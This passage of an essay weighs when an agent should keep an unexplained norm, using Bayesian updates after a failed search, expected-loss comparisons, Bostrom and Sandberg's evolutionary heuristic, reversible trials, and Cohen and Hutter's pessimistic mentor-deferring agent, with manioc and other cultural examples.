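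An agent can do better by using a separate *d* for each kind of benefit. Suppose the agent starts with a 25% chance that the weekly day off has a physical benefit, such as better health, a 25% chance that it has a slow social benefit, and a 50% chance that it has neither. If one exists, its search would find a physical benefit 95% of the time but a slow social one only 10% of the time. After the search fails, the chance of a physical benefit falls to about 2%, while that of a social one rises to about 31%. An agent that used 0.95 for both would conclude that the custom was almost certainly useless.

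The formula also depends on the agent honestly reporting when it fails to find a reason. An agent that can invent a purpose for any custom will seldom report a failure, so the formula will seldom be applied.

### Weighing the possible loss

Whether to keep the norm also depends on what is at stake, as in the choice of a cheaper substitute. If *q* is the probability that the norm is valuable, *L* the loss from dropping it if it is, and *C* the burden of keeping it, the agent should keep the norm when

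qL > C.

If dropping the norm risks a loss of 10 and keeping it imposes a burden of 1, the agent should keep it when *q* is above 10%. Suppose *q* is 44% but the agent thinks it is 5%. The agent drops the norm, which avoids the burden of 1 but loses 4.4 on average, so it is worse off by 3.4. If it instead underrates its search and thinks *q* is 44% when it is 5%, it keeps the norm. It then bears a burden of 1 to avoid an average loss of about 0.5, so it is worse off by only 0.5.

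If the burden is 4 instead of 1, the comparison reverses, with the timid agent worse off by 3.5 and the overconfident one by 0.4. Overestimating *d* is therefore more dangerous when a norm imposes little burden but might guard against something terrible, such as a rule against building in a certain meadow. Excessive caution does more harm when a norm is burdensome and its possible benefit is moderate, as with an exhausting ritual.

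*L* is hard to estimate when the agent doesn't know what the norm's benefit is. An agent that considered every catastrophe it could imagine would keep every norm forever. It can narrow the possibilities by looking for communities that live without the norm. If many of them have thrived for generations in similar conditions, dropping the norm is unlikely to ruin anyone, though a loss shared by all of them would be easy to miss.

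### Bostrom and Sandberg's questions

Bostrom and Sandberg wrote about changing the human body, but their approach can be adapted to norms. They ask of any proposed enhancement why, if it would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. An agent can similarly ask why, if people would be better off without a norm, they have not already dropped it. It doesn't need to know what the norm is for to answer this. Three kinds of answer would be reassuring:

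1. **Conditions have changed.** Bodies store fat readily because food used to be scarce. A strict rule about rationing grain may likewise have outlasted the famines that made it useful.
2. **People want something other than what selection favoured.** Contraception works against having descendants, but many people want it. A father may likewise reject an initiation rite even if it helps his village win wars.
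3. **The group could not make the change.** A smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so evolution can't remove the organ by shrinking it gradually, whereas a surgeon can take it out at once. Drivers can't change sides of the road one at a time either, but a government can switch them all in a day.

Bostrom and Sandberg say that if none of these answers is plausible, the change probably has an important effect that nobody has understood. A good answer removes that warning but does not guarantee success, because there may be more than one reason for the way things are. They also accept that long experience with a change can justify it even when nobody can answer the question.

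The Tukanoan mother would benefit from asking this. Her roots and cooking pots are like her grandmother's, she wants the same things as her neighbours, and any household could skip the two days of waiting at any time. Since she has no good explanation for why they all still wait, she should suspect that waiting has an effect she has missed. Chesterton's rule would not have led her to suspect this.

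An agent that finds no reason for a norm has to explain why the group kept scolding people who broke it. Fear of being scolded is not a sufficient explanation. It applies to every norm, useful or harmful, so it can't help the agent tell them apart.

When explanations conflict, as Harris's and Douglas's do over the pork taboo, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend working out what each one implies about the proposed change. If some favour the change and others don't, the agent can follow the balance of probabilities, look for more evidence or abandon the change. The agent should also worry less when it can't explain a table manner than when it can't explain a kidney, because natural selection has shaped kidneys for far longer than anything has shaped table manners.

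### Deference and trials

An agent could avoid all these judgements by deferring to every unexplained norm until somebody shows that it does harm. This policy suits an agent that doesn't know how good its searches are, and it adds little burden when the norms are easy to follow. But small burdens add up, and forty customs that each take an hour a week would fill a working week. The policy also leaves harmful norms in place when their harm is as hard to see as the benefits the agent is trying to protect.

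Reversible local trials, in which a few villages drop the norm while others keep it alive, offer a way to learn more.

A trial is another kind of search, so the agent can use the same formula, with *d* now standing for the chance that the trial would reveal a loss if there were one. Suppose the earlier search left the norm with a 44% chance of being valuable. If the villages drop the norm for a year, and a trial that short would reveal a slow harm only 5% of the time, seeing no harm lowers the chance to 43%. If they drop it for five years, and that trial would reveal the harm 90% of the time, seeing no harm lowers the chance to 7%.

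The mother's experiments with manioc were like the short trial. Dropping the planting schedule in one Balinese district for several years would have been more like the long one. Before starting a trial, an agent should state what kind of harm it expects to see and how soon. If it can't, people should not be much reassured when nothing happens.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

An agent can also protect itself against harms that nobody has described. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that plans for the worst case. It has many possible models of the world, and acts as follows:

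1. It takes the most probable models, one after another, until they cover more than a set share β of its total belief, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it calculates the expected reward under each of these models and takes the lowest figure.
3. It picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It estimates what a mentor would achieve, and is more likely to let the mentor act if the mentor might do much better. If even its best plan could earn nothing, it always hands over.

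Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent, like the cautious agent Mentee, ends up doing at least as well as its mentor and asking for help less and less. They also prove a theorem about precedent, which covers any event that has never happened and that a computer could recognise within certain limits of time and memory. By raising β towards 100%, designers can make the agent as unlikely as they like to be the first to cause such an event.

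The proof uses a model of a world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and gives no reward afterward. Since the event has never happened, this model fits all observations so far as well as the true one does. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering the model and gives a score of zero to any plan that would cause the event. Such an agent would protect a family that eats manioc without knowing about cyanide. If no household had ever eaten the starch without the two-day wait, the agent would take seriously a world in which doing so ends all reward.

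This is much more cautious than weighing probabilities. Suppose the agent considers only two possibilities, and after a failed search it assigns a 4.8% chance that the norm is valuable. With β at 95%, the agent ignores that possibility because the other has a probability of 95.2%. With β at 96%, it must consider both, and it keeps the norm whenever the possible loss is greater than the burden, however unlikely the loss is. It would accept a guaranteed burden of 4 to avoid a 4.8% chance of losing 10.

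The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads brings twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Similarly, it could drop a norm more often than its elders do, if they sometimes drop it too.

This agent's calculations are intractable except with very simple models of the world. The guarantee also doesn't cover the mentor's actions. If an elder once skips the waiting and the family feels fine, skipping it is no longer unprecedented, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the agent skipping it too. And the agent would keep to bad precedents as strictly as good ones. If nobody in a village had ever given boiled water to a patient with a fever, the agent would not give it either.
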